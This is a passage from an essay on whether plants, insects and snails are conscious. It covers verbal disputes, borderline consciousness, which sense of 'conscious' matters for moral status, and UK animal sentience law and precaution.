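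The theory also makes it hard to count conscious beings. Plant cells contain mitochondria and chloroplasts, structures that descend from free-living bacteria. Baluška and others have proposed that a plant cell derives from four ancestral cells whose consciousnesses merged into one. Mallatt and colleagues object that no evidence supports this. They also point out that some defenders of plant consciousness say both that consciousness began with the first cells and that it began with the first plants.

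Even if every cell in an oak were conscious, the oak might not be. A stadium full of conscious people is not conscious, as far as anyone knows. Baluška and Yokawa say that electrical signals join a plant's cells into a single "cognitive self", but signals also pass between people. As Godfrey-Smith puts it, "you and I might communicate closely, and still be two". To show that the oak itself has experiences, defenders of the theory would have to explain what combines many small experiences into one, and then show that an oak has it.

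## How much of the disagreement is only about words?

Two people can agree about everything a cell does and still disagree about whether it is conscious, if one means that it senses sugar and the other means that it feels something. Many disputes about bees and plants are partly about words in this way. We can find out how much by asking both sides to state their claims without the disputed word.

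### Chalmers's test

In *Verbal Disputes* (2011), David Chalmers retells William James's story of a man who walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving, so that the trunk is always between them. Everyone agrees about where the man and the squirrel went, but whether he went round the squirrel depends on what "going round" means. He did if it means passing to the north, east, south and west of the squirrel, but not if it means being in front of the squirrel, then beside it, then behind it, because its belly faced him throughout.

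Chalmers turns this into a test:

1. Forbid the contested word, along with its synonyms.
2. Ask both people to state something they still disagree about that is part of the original dispute.
3. If they can, the dispute is not only about words. If they can't, it probably is.

Two people may agree about Pluto's size, its orbit and everything else, and disagree only about whether to call it a planet. People who disagree about whether a man is a murderer usually also disagree about what he did, such as whether he stabbed someone.

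The test has an important exception. Suppose two people disagree about whether mice are conscious. If we forbid the word "conscious", they can still argue about whether mice have experiences, or whether there is something it is like to be a mouse. If we forbid those phrases too, they may have no way left to state their disagreement. Chalmers thinks it may still be about more than words, because a few concepts, which he calls "bedrock" concepts, are so basic that we can't explain a dispute about them in simpler terms. They include experience and moral obligation.

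We can't use the test to tell whether a disagreement is fundamental or whether there was never anything more to argue about. Dennett, for example, thinks that once we know what a mouse can discriminate and report, and what it can think about its own mind, any further question about its consciousness is empty. Chalmers thinks we would still have to ask whether the mouse feels anything.

### Three disputes without the word "conscious"

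Trewavas calls plants conscious because they detect changes, assess them and adjust, while Mallatt and colleagues call an organism conscious only if it has experiences. When people argue about what something is, Chalmers suggests replacing the disputed word with two new ones. We could say that an organism is conscious₁ if it meets Trewavas's definition and conscious₂ if it has experiences. Both sides agree that a shaded plant detects its neighbours and grows a longer stem. If "assess" means only that the plant combines several signals, they can also agree that it is conscious₁.

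Most of this dispute therefore disappears. Trewavas's argument from integrated information theory remains, because that theory is about experience. The question of what "conscious" ought to mean also remains, and Chalmers thinks such a question can matter even when the facts are settled. One reason to reserve the word for conscious₂ is that readers told that plants are conscious will probably assume plants feel something.

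Agreement can also be merely verbal. Trewavas and Mallatt accept nearly the same definition of consciousness, but only because they mean different things by "aware", and they no longer agree once the definition is stated without that word.

The dispute between Calvo and Mallatt is about more than words by this test, because both are talking about experience. Calvo thinks there could be something it is like to be a plant, and Mallatt and colleagues think there isn't. On Chalmers's view, this disagreement can't be put in more basic terms. Someone who sides with Dennett could say that the two sides just can't explain what they mean by experience, but would have to admit that they also have a real disagreement about whether plants predict what will happen. An experiment could settle that without anyone mentioning experience, though Calvo and Mallatt might still disagree about whether plants feel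 anything.

The argument over insects would also survive without the word "conscious", because Klein and Barron could still disagree with Key about whether a person with a midbrain but no cortex could feel anything. Some confusion would disappear, though. *Can a marker approach exclude?* distinguishes the question of which organisms are conscious from the question of which ones we can know to be conscious. A sceptic who says that insects aren't conscious may mean only that nobody has good evidence that they are, and many defenders of insect experience could accept that.

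Chalmers warns against assuming that informed people who disagree this widely must mean different things by "conscious." If one group says that flies are conscious and another says that only humans are, the first may mean that flies perceive things and the second that only humans reflect on themselves. But both groups could also be talking about experience and disagree about which organisms have it.

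*Is There Something It's Like to Be a Garden Snail?* (2020), by Eric Schwitzgebel, gives one reason people might disagree even when they mean the same thing by "consciousness". We need a good theory of consciousness to work out how common it is, but people judge theories partly by how common they already think it is. Most people would reject a theory on which protons have experiences, or one on which dogs have none. But they disagree about insects and snails from the start, so a theory that seems reasonable to one person looks absurd to another.

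### Are garden snails conscious?

Schwitzgebel thinks that even if everyone agrees "conscious" means having experiences, there are still three possible answers to whether garden snails are conscious: "yes", "no" and "gong". "Gong" means that the question doesn't deserve a yes or a no.

The argument that snails have experiences starts with dogs. If dogs have experiences, these are presumably quite complex, so simpler animals probably have simpler ones. The same reasoning applies to mice, and then to toads. If experience stops somewhere above snails, it either vanishes suddenly between two similar species or fades until some lizard has detailed vision but almost no visual experience, and neither seems likely.

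The case for "no" is that complicated nervous systems can apparently work without experience. The human gut has about half a billion neurons, compared with 60,000 in a snail's central nervous system, and it can run digestion even when cut off from the brain. Yet it is far from clear that the gut feels anything.

"Gong" could be right if snails are a borderline case, as turquoise is a borderline case of green. Schwitzgebel argues for borderline cases in *Borderline consciousness, when it's neither determinately true nor determinately false that experience is present* (2023). He says there are only four possibilities:

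1. Nothing is conscious.
2. Everything is conscious.
3. A sharp line separates what is conscious from what isn't.
4. There are borderline cases.

He sets aside the first two as very hard to believe. His argument against a sharp line is that most scientific theories base consciousness on something that comes in degrees, such as how widely the brain shares information or how flexibly an animal learns. If what matters is linking events across a gap in time, for example, it would be odd if a snail that could manage a ten-second gap had experiences and one that could manage only nine seconds had none.

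Snails show how gradual these differences can be. In one experiment, snails that had learned to connect the smells of apple and pear then smelled pear while tasting carrot. Afterwards they responded to the smell of apple more as they would to food. A slug, *Limax maximus*, can learn to avoid two smells in combination while still approaching each alone. These are two of the abilities that make up unlimited associative learning, but a snail's learning is not unlimited. If a rat has enough of this kind of learning for experience and a jellyfish has too little, a snail could easily be somewhere in between.

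Godfrey-Smith, who thinks that experience evolved gradually, also accepts borderline cases. If there were a sharp line between animals that feel and animals that don't, then at some point an animal that felt nothing would have had offspring that felt something, although the two were almost identical.

An organism with very little experience is still conscious, whereas a borderline case is neither clearly conscious nor clearly not conscious. A snail with one faint sensation of touch would be conscious, and so is a person who is half awake. In the same way, someone whose only money is a five-cent coin still has money. It is less clear whether they have any if the coin is lying on a table and a creditor is reaching for it.

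### Is experience either present or absent?

Many philosophers reject borderline cases of consciousness because they can't imagine one. If I try to imagine what it is like to be in a borderline state, I think of something dim or confused, but that is already an experience. Antony is among those who think experience must be either present or absent.

Schwitzgebel replies, in *An Argument for the Existence of Borderline Cases of Consciousness* (2021), that it is paradoxical to demand that we imagine what a borderline state is like. Anyone who succeeded would have imagined a state that was definitely like something. *Borderline consciousness?* (2023), which summarizes his argument, also compares such states to imaginary numbers, which most students find impossible to picture but mathematicians can't do without.

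I find this reply convincing. It explains why borderline cases would seem impossible even if they existed, so our failure to imagine them is poor evidence against them. But it doesn't show that any exist, and the case for that depends on the argument about degrees.

Michael Tye once thought that consciousness was vague but later came to think that experience itself is sharp, according to *Michael Tye on Vagueness about Consciousness* (2021). The later view has a serious drawback. Barcellos (2025) reports in *Why We Must Care About Animal Consciousness* that Tye also thinks nearly everything physical comes in degrees, except for properties at some hypothetical level deeper than quantum physics. Keeping experience sharp may therefore require placing it at that level, which leads towards the view that even the smallest particles have something to do with consciousness.

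David Papineau has suggested a different reason why there might be no answer. It could be indeterminate whether "consciousness" refers to signals passing back and forth in sensory areas, a global workspace or higher-order thought. Adult humans may have all three, so they would count as conscious whichever the word refers to. A bee that had the back-and-forth signals but no higher-order thoughts would be conscious on one reading and not on another. If nothing about how we use the word favours either reading, there would be no further fact about whether the bee is conscious.

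Birch (2022) thinks that one popular form of materialism makes this hard to avoid. On that view, the concept of phenomenal consciousness might refer to a property of neurons found only in mammals or to a way of functioning that many more animals share. There might then be no definite answer to whether birds, fish, insects or octopuses are conscious. Papineau's view would also make the results of Chalmers's test less clear. Two people who both say they mean experience might still not be discussing the same thing, because even "experience" would not refer to one thing.

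### Carruthers's argument that there is no fact of the matter

Peter Carruthers makes a stronger claim, that there is no fact of the matter about whether any non-human animal has experiences. He relies on global workspace theory, which he takes to explain human experience completely. His argument in *The Negative Semantic Argument* (2020) goes roughly like this:

1. In humans, experience just is sensory information that the brain broadcasts to systems for reasoning, reporting and reflecting.
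2. Experience is all or nothing.
3. In humans, broadcasting is all or nothing too, because brain activity either crosses a threshold and spreads widely or fails to.
4. In other animals, the systems that receive the information resemble ours to varying degrees and in different respects.
5. Nothing in our concept of experience settles how close the resemblance has to be.
6. Therefore, there is no fact of the matter about whether these animals have experiences.

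We could decide to call an animal conscious if its workspace was, say, 70 per cent like ours, but we would be choosing that threshold rather than discovering it. Carruthers thinks this doesn't matter, because if we knew everything about how a honeybee's mind works and how it differs from ours, there would be nothing left to find out.

*The Positive Semantic Argument*, also by Carruthers, argues for the same conclusion without assuming that experience is all or nothing. Suppose you visit part of a city and think, "This is the sort of neighbourhood where we should live", without being able to say exactly why. Another neighbourhood is of the same sort if somebody with your tastes would react to it the same way. Carruthers thinks that the concepts we use for our own experiences work like this. To ask whether a monkey has a feeling like *this* is to ask whether you would recognise it as the same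 sort of feeling if the monkey's mind contained your ability to make such judgements. But a monkey with that ability could reflect on its own mental states, so it would no longer have a monkey's mind, and the question therefore has no answer.

Carruthers's argument that the question is unanswerable seems too quick. I can't check whether an empty room is as quiet as this one by putting a listener in it, because then it would not be empty, but the room is still either as quiet or not. Carruthers would say that we can identify quietness without a listener, whereas there is no further property of experience to look for. That may be so, but then his conclusion depends mostly on denying that such a property exists, and the story about the monkey adds little.

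Birch (2020), in *Global Workspace Theory and Animal Consciousness*, points to a double standard in how Carruthers treats two ordinary beliefs about experience. One is that experience is all or nothing, and the other is that there is always a fact about whether an animal has it. Carruthers holds that scientific discoveries can't overturn the first, but he is willing to give up the second. Schwitzgebel starts from much the same evidence, that animals have something like a workspace to varying degrees, but gives up the all-or-nothing belief instead. On his view, many animals could be definitely conscious and only some would be borderline.

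Birch also thinks scientists might discover a central broadcasting mechanism that many animals definitely share. A monkey's brain might broadcast the same way ours does, even if the information reached fewer or simpler systems. If this mechanism turned out to be what matters for experience in humans, there would be a fact about which animals have experiences.

Carruthers replies that our concept of experience does not refer to a hidden mechanism the way "water" refers to H2O, because we don't intend it to. Barcellos objects that Carruthers has not shown what people intend, and reports a dilemma that Birch raised. People who think "this hurts" are not thinking about broadcast information. If their intentions fix what they refer to, it is unclear why they would be referring to broadcasting. If not, they might be referring to a mechanism that scientists could find in other animals.

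Black, in *The global workspace theory, the phenomenal concept strategy, and the distribution of consciousness*, argues that Carruthers's reasoning proves too much. Black adds that it extends easily to other cognitive theories of consciousness, which makes it a problem for the whole field. It also applies to people, and Carruthers accepts that there is no fact about whether babies and some adults with brain damage have experiences. Many readers will see that as a good reason to reject one of his premises. The premise that experience is all or nothing looks easiest to give up.

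### If experience is an illusion

Illusionists such as Keith Frankish deny that anything, including us, has phenomenal consciousness. They think introspection gives us the false impression that our mental states have special qualities. If you burn your hand, the illusionist accepts that you are in a state that makes you pull away, worry about the injury and say it hurts, but denies that this state has a further quality that only you can know.

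Leonard Dung, a philosopher who works on animal minds, has argued that research on insect consciousness would go on much as before if illusionism were true. Illusionism applies to humans as much as to bees, so it gives us no reason to think that bees lack anything we have. Researchers would still want to know whether a bee with a burnt antenna is in the kind of state that we call pain in ourselves.

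Schwitzgebel suggests that illusionists could use "quasi-consciousness" for whatever scientifically respectable property is present in the cases philosophers regard as clearly conscious, such as a stubbed toe, and absent in the clearly unconscious ones, such as the release of growth hormone. If several properties fit, they should choose the one most useful to science. Illusionists would then have to decide, like everyone else, whether there is a sharp line or there are borderline cases.

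An illusionist, for example, would not need to change Birch's proposed masking experiments on bees. The illusionist would only describe the human experiments behind them differently, as tests of when people *believe* they are having an experience.

By Chalmers's test, some disputes about illusionism seem to be about words. An illusionist and a materialist who believes in experience might agree about everything in the brain and differ only over whether any of it should be called "phenomenal consciousness". An illusionist's disagreement with Chalmers is about more than words, because Chalmers thinks that questions about experience would remain open even after we had settled how the brain works.

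### Profiles instead of a single scale

In *Dimensions of Animal Consciousness*, Birch, Schnell and Clayton (2020) think that no single scale can show whether one animal is more conscious than another. If a crow's visual experience were more detailed than an octopus's but the octopus had a richer sense of touch, there would be no obvious way to rank them. Birch and colleagues propose five dimensions, which together give each species a profile. The table applies these dimensions to the garden snail, using facts that Schwitzgebel collects.

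| Dimension | What varies | Evidence about the garden snail |
|---|---|---|
| Perceptual richness | How much detail each sense provides | Its eyes detect light, dark and the direction of a light source, but apparently not shapes. It finds its way mainly by smell and touch. |
| Evaluative richness | How finely experiences differ in how good or bad they are | It stops eating when full and balances food against sex depending on hunger and arousal. Some snails and slugs learn to avoid a food after one bad experience. |
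| Integration at a time | How far experiences at one moment form a single whole | It combines information from different senses. But its central nervous system consists of several clumps of neurons, and most of its neurons are elsewhere, mainly in its tentacles. |
| Integration across time | How far experiences connect past, present and future | Land snails return to a home range to rest, and snails can learn chains of associations. Neither shows that they recall past events. |
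| Self-consciousness | How far the animal is aware of itself as distinct from the world | It can right itself and coordinate its body, which need not involve any awareness of itself. |

The profile makes some disagreements more precise. Someone who says that snails are barely conscious might mean that they see very little, that they have no sense of the past or that they don't care much about what happens to them. The evidence that they see very little is much better than the evidence that they don't care much. The profile also lets us ask whether a snail would have one subject of experience or several, a question that a single scale would hide. Schwitzgebel mentions that each main clump of neurons, or even each tentacle, might have its own experiences.

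But nothing in the last column shows that the snail has any experiences. Its eyes would still detect light, and it would still stop eating when full, even if it felt nothing. The profile describes what the snail's experiences might be like if it has them, so it helps answer the Phenomenological Question much more than the Distribution Question. A low position on all five dimensions would not make the snail a borderline case either, since an animal with simple experiences is still conscious.

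Dung and Albert Newen tried to address both questions in 2023 with a framework of ten dimensions, each linked to cognitive abilities that researchers can test. The framework separates strong indicators that an animal has experiences from weak ones. They start from human consciousness because we understand it best, but expect to revise the framework as researchers learn more about other species. Newen says they compare behaviour rather than brains because we don't know enough about how the brain produces experience, even in humans, and the species they want to compare have very different brains (Ruhr University Bochum, 2023).

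This improves on a profile that doesn't cover whether the animal has experiences. However, calling an indicator strong assumes that the ability goes with experience in other species, which sceptics about insects doubt. Dung and Newen link consciousness closely to perception and to complex learning and memory, so they could easily miss an animal that felt a great deal but learned little. Their ten dimensions also can't settle whether there is a fact of the matter about an animal's consciousness. Schwitzgebel, Carruthers and an illusionist could all fill in the same profile for a snail and still disagree about whether it is conscious, borderline or neither.

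## Which sense matters for ethics and law?

A cook has to decide how to kill a live crab even though philosophers disagree about whether it is conscious and which sense of "conscious" should affect the decision. Many who write about animals choose sentience, but others choose experience of any kind or self-awareness, and some think that having desires or being alive is enough.

In 1789, the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham argued that the law should protect animals from cruelty. For him, the question that mattered was "Can they suffer?" He wrote that the French had discovered that black skin was no reason to abandon a human being to a tormentor, and he hoped people would one day say the same about the number of an animal's legs or the hairiness of its skin. He also rejected the ability to reason or talk as the dividing line, because a grown horse or dog is more rational than a month-old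 baby.

A being has moral status if it matters in moral decisions for its own sake. Chalmers writes in *Sentience and Moral Status* that the standard view is that dogs have moral status and cups don't. In *Animal Liberation* (1975), Peter Singer argued that a being must be able to suffer or enjoy things to have any interests at all. Being kicked along a road can't matter to a stone, but a mouse has an interest in not being kicked, because it would hurt.

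In *Materialism and the Moral Status of Animals*, Birch (2022) explains why some other senses of "conscious" matter less. Patients in a vegetative state sleep and wake, as do crabs and insects, but this doesn't tell us how to treat them. If an animal can use information to reason and act, we still want to know whether it feels anything. Even representing things as good or bad may not be enough. In one experiment, larger sums of money seemed to motivate people more than smaller ones even when the amounts appeared too briefly to see, so the brain can perhaps assign value unconsciously. Birch thinks that an animal whose evaluations were all unconscious would have a weaker moral claim than one that felt them, but he leaves open whether it would have any claim at all.

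### Experience without pleasure or pain

Sentientism, the view that moral status depends on sentience, is as ambiguous as the word "sentience". Chalmers thinks that experience is probably necessary for moral status but that pleasure and pain are not. He imagines "philosophical Vulcans", named after the unemotional aliens in *Star Trek*, who see, think and pursue goals such as advancing science, but never feel pleasure, pain, joy or distress. He thinks it would be monstrous to kill one to save an hour's drive.

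Chalmers also asks us to imagine people whose pleasures and pains are all tiny. He argues that their lives surely matter about as much as anyone else's, and that it would be strange if removing the last trace of feeling made them matter far less. Some opponents reply that a being without feelings couldn't want anything. Chalmers answers that wanting is not the same as liking, so a Vulcan might want to finish its research without ever enjoying it.

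But a Vulcan also thinks and plans, which may be why killing it seems so wrong. The philosopher Declan Smithies imagines a blob on the ocean floor that occasionally experiences brightness and nothing else. Nothing can make its life go better or worse, so Smithies concludes that it has no moral status. Chalmers is inclined to give it some, but he isn't sure.

Birch plausibly suggests that the two cases seem so different because what matters is whether a being's interests register in its experience. A Vulcan can be consciously aware that its research has failed without feeling disappointed, while the blob apparently has no interests for its experience to register. Animals that can't reflect on their goals need pleasure and pain for their interests to register, so for a bee we should ask whether anything feels good or bad to it.

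Chalmers expects the choice between these views to make little difference for real animals, because he thinks good and bad feelings are among the most primitive kinds of experience. He finds it very plausible that insects feel pain if they are conscious at all. But nobody has shown this, and some insects walk normally on a crushed foot, which is some evidence against it.

### Self-awareness and killing

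In *Practical Ethics*, Singer treats killing as a separate question from causing pain. Only a being that is aware of itself as existing over time can want to go on living, and killing it frustrates that desire. Singer therefore thinks it is normally worse to kill a self-aware being than one that is not, although equal pains matter equally whoever feels them.

On this view, hurting a bee would be wrong if the bee can feel pain, but killing it painlessly would be much less serious unless it has some idea of its own future. We couldn't use the mirror test to find out whether it does, because an animal could recognise its face without thinking about its future.

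Singer's view implies that killing a newborn baby wrongs the baby less than killing an adult wrongs the adult, and many people reject it for that reason. They might say that death is bad because it takes away the good experiences a being would have had. On that view, a bee that enjoys sugar would lose something by dying, even if it can't think about next week.

### Interests without experience

Kammerer's *Ethics without sentience* argues that we should stop basing ethics on experience altogether. We are certain that pain is bad because its badness seems obvious when we attend to it. But Kammerer thinks that if pain is a physical process, it is quite different from how it seems in introspection, so we should be less confident in what introspection seems to reveal about its value. Other moral impressions have turned out to be wrong. Most ancient Greeks, for example, seem to have seen nothing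 intrinsically bad about slavery.

Kammerer still thinks hurting animals can be wrong. An animal in pain usually wants the pain to stop, and pain could be bad because it frustrates this desire. Researchers can find out what an animal wants without knowing whether it feels anything. Desires range from the simplest ways of valuing things, which some biologists attribute to bacteria, to a person's lasting concern for someone else. Kammerer would give more weight to the more sophisticated desires.

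But introspection might be wrong about what pain is and still right that it is bad, just as someone can misunderstand how a poison works but know that it makes them ill. Kammerer replies that anyone who says this has to explain why introspection would be reliable about value in particular. Leonard Dung has defended the moral importance of sentience against Kammerer, who responded in *Sentientism still under threat* (2024). Kammerer's own proposal has a similar problem, because it isn't obvious why satisfying a desire should matter if nobody ever feels the desire or its frustration.

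The philosopher Paul Taylor went further and argued that all living things count morally. Taylor (1981) called his theory "life-centered" in *The Ethics of Respect for Nature*. According to Abplanalp, Taylor regarded each organism as an individual "pursuing its own good in its own way". Stripping the bark from an oak is bad for the oak, whether or not it feels anything. A sceptic can answer that running a car without oil is bad for the car, yet nobody owes the car anything. Gene Spitler objected that Taylor's view makes killing insects and wildflowers as bad as killing people. Taylor (1983) defended the view against this charge in *In Defense of Biocentrism*.

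A Swiss government committee has tried to work out what such a view would require. Switzerland's constitution obliges people to take account of the "dignity of living beings" when they handle animals, plants and other organisms. In 2008, the Federal Ethics Committee on Non-Human Biotechnology (ECNH) published *The dignity of living beings with regard to plants*. A clear majority of the committee's members thought that organisms count morally because they are alive. Only a small group thought plants are probably sentient, but a majority would not rule it out and considered that possibility morally relevant.

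The members all agreed that harming plants arbitrarily is wrong. Their example was a farmer who mows grass for his animals and then, on the way home, knocks the heads off wild flowers for no reason. Most thought he does something bad to the flowers themselves, while a minority objected only to the attitude his behaviour expresses. The majority also accepted any action towards plants that people need to take to preserve themselves, as long as it is appropriate and they take precautions. A post on the Oxford Uehiro Centre's ethics blog complained that Swiss researchers now had to explain in grant applications how they respected the dignity of plants, and that the guidelines only added to the confusion.

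The table shows what each view implies for a bee and a tree.

| What matters | Bee | Tree |
|---|---|---|
| Sentience (Bentham, Singer) | It counts if some of its experiences feel good or bad. | It counts only if it can feel, and there is no good evidence that it can. |
| Experience of any kind (Chalmers) | It counts if it has any experiences, even if nothing hurts. | It probably doesn't count, though Chalmers leaves open whether trees have a lesser moral status without experience. |
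| Self-awareness, in the case of killing (Singer) | Killing it painlessly is a lesser wrong unless it has some idea of its own future. | Killing it doesn't wrong the tree. |
| Desires (Kammerer) | It counts if it wants things, as its choices between feeders suggest. | It counts only on a very undemanding definition of desire. |
| Life (Taylor) | It counts because it is alive. | It counts because it is alive. |

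Someone who wants to protect an old oak therefore doesn't have to claim that it is conscious. They could agree with Taylor, or point out that people and other animals benefit from the tree.

### If there is no fact about which animals feel

Basing moral status on experience is difficult if there is sometimes no fact about whether an animal has experiences. Birch thinks many materialists face this problem because we form our concept of experience by attending to our own experiences, and doing so doesn't tell us which physical process the concept refers to.

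Suppose, for example, that whenever people have an experience, information spreads widely through the brain, and that certain cells in the cortex make this happen. Birch calls the function F and the mechanism N. They always occur together in humans, so nothing about how we apply the concept to ourselves settles which of them it refers to. A bird or an octopus might have F but not N, because its brain would produce the same function in a different way. Birch's argument is roughly:

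1. If a being's interests register in its experience, they deserve higher priority than those of a similar being that feels nothing.
2. Many animals that are not mammals represent things as good or bad, so whether they meet this condition depends on whether they experience these states.
3. These animals have F but not N, and nothing settles which of the two "experience" refers to.
4. Therefore, there is no fact about whether their interests deserve higher priority.

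Birch thinks that F and N would explain equally well, for example, why people remember what they consciously saw, F in terms of what the brain does and N in terms of its cells. If Birch is right, scientists could not choose between F and N by finding out which explains more.

A few borderline animals would not cause much trouble, but this argument could apply to every bird, fish and insect. Birch considers several ways to treat them. One is to let each person choose whether to treat such animals as conscious, provided they are consistent. But then somebody who arbitrarily decided that birds don't count would have to disregard octopuses too. Another is to treat these animals exactly like definitely conscious ones whenever they might suffer. Then, if we could save only one of two animals from torture, it would make no difference that only one of them was definitely conscious.

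We could also give definitely conscious animals more weight. Birch objects that a species of bird might one day evolve human-level intelligence and form its own concept of experience. By the same reasoning, the birds could decide that humans matter less because we lack the mechanism found in bird brains.

The birds would seem to be making a mistake, which suggests that F matters more than N. But this would be a moral judgement about which property deserves our concern, and someone could accept it while thinking that the word "experience" doesn't refer to either one in particular. Kammerer uses similar reasoning to argue that experience can't be what matters morally. Birch says only that the problem might make us hope that a different theory of mind is true, and he admits that this hope is not evidence.

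### Two declarations

In July 2012, a group of neuroscientists stated in the Cambridge Declaration on Consciousness that all mammals and birds, and many other animals including octopuses, have the neurological substrates that generate consciousness. They did not define "consciousness". They discussed emotional feelings in some animals, but for insects they cited brain circuits for attention, sleep and decision making. Those circuits suggest wakefulness, and perhaps access, more directly than they suggest feeling.

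The 2024 New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness is more careful. It states that there is "strong scientific support" for conscious experience in other mammals and birds. For all vertebrates and many invertebrates, including insects, it claims "at least a realistic possibility" (Quanta Magazine, 2024). Its third point is that it is "irresponsible to ignore" such a possibility in decisions that affect the animal (reproduced in Silene, *The New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness*).

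The declaration's background document focuses on phenomenal consciousness, but some news outlets used other senses. IFLScience defined consciousness as an animal's awareness of itself or its surroundings. By that definition, insects are almost certainly conscious. Sentient Media wrote that the main question is whether animals can experience pain or pleasure, which is narrower than what the signatories claimed.

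The neuroscientist Hakwan Lau criticised the declaration in *Premature declarations on animal consciousness hinder progress*, published in The Transmitter. He objects that the signatories mean phenomenal consciousness but mostly cite flexible behaviour, such as learning and problem-solving. People with blindsight can learn to react to threats they say they don't see, and even plants and decapitated insects show some signs of learning. Birch, who helped write the declaration, told Lau that experience and flexible behaviour are different concepts but may turn out to be closely related.

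Lau is right that the behaviour doesn't prove that these animals have experiences, but a "realistic possibility" in insects doesn't require proof. His criticism of the claim of "wide agreement" is stronger, since LeDoux and some other researchers doubt the evidence even for rodents. Lau also reports that dozens of researchers signed an open letter calling the Cambridge Declaration premature.

### The UK's Sentience Act

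The UK's *Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022* covers all vertebrates except humans, all cephalopods and all decapods, including little-studied shrimps as well as crabs. Parliament added cephalopods and decapods after Birch's team had assessed them against its eight criteria. The team had advised against protecting only the best-studied species, because the others would then go unprotected for lack of research.

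The Act does not define "sentient". Defra's *Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022 Explanatory Notes* (2022) cite a European Commission document that explained sentience as being "capable of feeling pleasure and pain". That document concerned an EU treaty, so it does not settle what the word means in the Act. Parliament avoided the need for a definition by listing the animals the Act covers.

The Act requires the government to maintain an Animal Sentience Committee, which can report on whether ministers have given "all due regard" to how a policy might harm the welfare of these animals. The relevant minister must then respond to Parliament within three months, not counting long parliamentary breaks. Ministers don't have to follow the committee's advice, and Defra says that animal welfare need not take precedence over other considerations. The Act creates no offences, so boiling a lobster alive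 does not break it.

Laws that do restrict how people treat animals often cover fewer species. In January 2026, the Animal Sentience Committee compared these laws in *Welfare implications of legislative differences in the definition of 'animals'*. The Animal Welfare Act 2006 covers only vertebrates. The law on scientific procedures also covers octopuses but not crabs, so a researcher can carry out a painful experiment on a crab without a licence. The committee found no scientific justification for these differences. It recommended a clear process for reviewing evidence of sentience and mentioned the growing discussion about some insects and arachnids.

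On 26 November 2026, 126 academics and professionals supported these recommendations in an open letter to two ministers. *Breaking News* (Veit, 2026) reproduces the letter, which Veit signed. The signatories want other welfare laws to protect the animals covered by the Sentience Act. They also want the government to set out when new evidence should lead it to consider adding more animals. Ministers can already add invertebrates if both Houses of Parliament approve, but there is no standing process for deciding when to consider it. Veit thinks this matters most for insects, which companies farm for food and animal feed.

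The signatories do not ask ministers to add insects now. But they say the New York Declaration recognises a realistic possibility of "sentience" in insects, whereas the declaration refers to "conscious experience". If "sentience" means the capacity for pleasure and pain, this is a stronger claim than the declaration makes.

### How far should precaution go?

A precautionary approach protects animals before anyone has proved that they can suffer, because waiting for proof might allow a great deal of suffering. In a 2017 paper, Birch proposed that the law should protect a whole order of animals, such as decapods, if sound experiments have found at least one credible indicator of sentience in at least one of its species. This is a low standard, but testing every species separately could take centuries.

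Another approach is to weigh the probability that an animal suffers against the cost of protecting it. Suppose, with invented figures, that there is a 10 per cent chance that lobsters suffer when boiled alive, and that a restaurant boils 500 a year. The expected number of painful deaths is 50 a year. If stunning the lobsters first prevents the pain and costs little, the restaurant should do it, even though they probably feel nothing.

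Some people worry that precaution would have no limit. That worry is serious if "sentient" means only able to sense and respond, because plants and bacteria would then be sentient, and anyone who thought sentience deserved protection would have to protect them. Birch's standard would also be far too easy to meet if any kind of learning counted as a credible indicator. If extended beyond animals, it would then protect even the single-celled *Stentor*, which can habituate. An indicator should be something we have reason to connect with good or bad experiences.

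Using the narrow sense of "sentience" does not solve the whole problem, because nobody can prove that bacteria feel nothing. A human body contains roughly 40 trillion bacteria. If there were a one-in-a-billion chance that bacteria are sentient, the expected number of sentient bacteria in each person would be 40,000, and taking antibiotics would begin to seem like a serious moral decision.

Requiring a "realistic possibility" of sentience avoids this result, but refusing to rule sentience out, as the Swiss majority did for plants, does not. The choice of threshold is partly a practical judgement, but it isn't completely arbitrary. The one-in-a-billion figure rests on no evidence, and one in a trillion would be just as easy to defend. For bees, researchers have evidence from trade-offs and reactions to taste, though sceptics can explain it without assuming that bees feel anything.

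Precaution also has drawbacks. Lau reports that statements about fish sentience have made it harder to get funding for research, and he worries that headlines about conscious insects will encourage misinformed activism. The protection we give an animal should depend on such drawbacks as well as on how likely it is to suffer and how badly. If an insect farm could switch to a quicker method of killing its larvae for very little money, even a modest chance that they feel pain would be reason enough to switch, though it might not be reason enough to close the farm.
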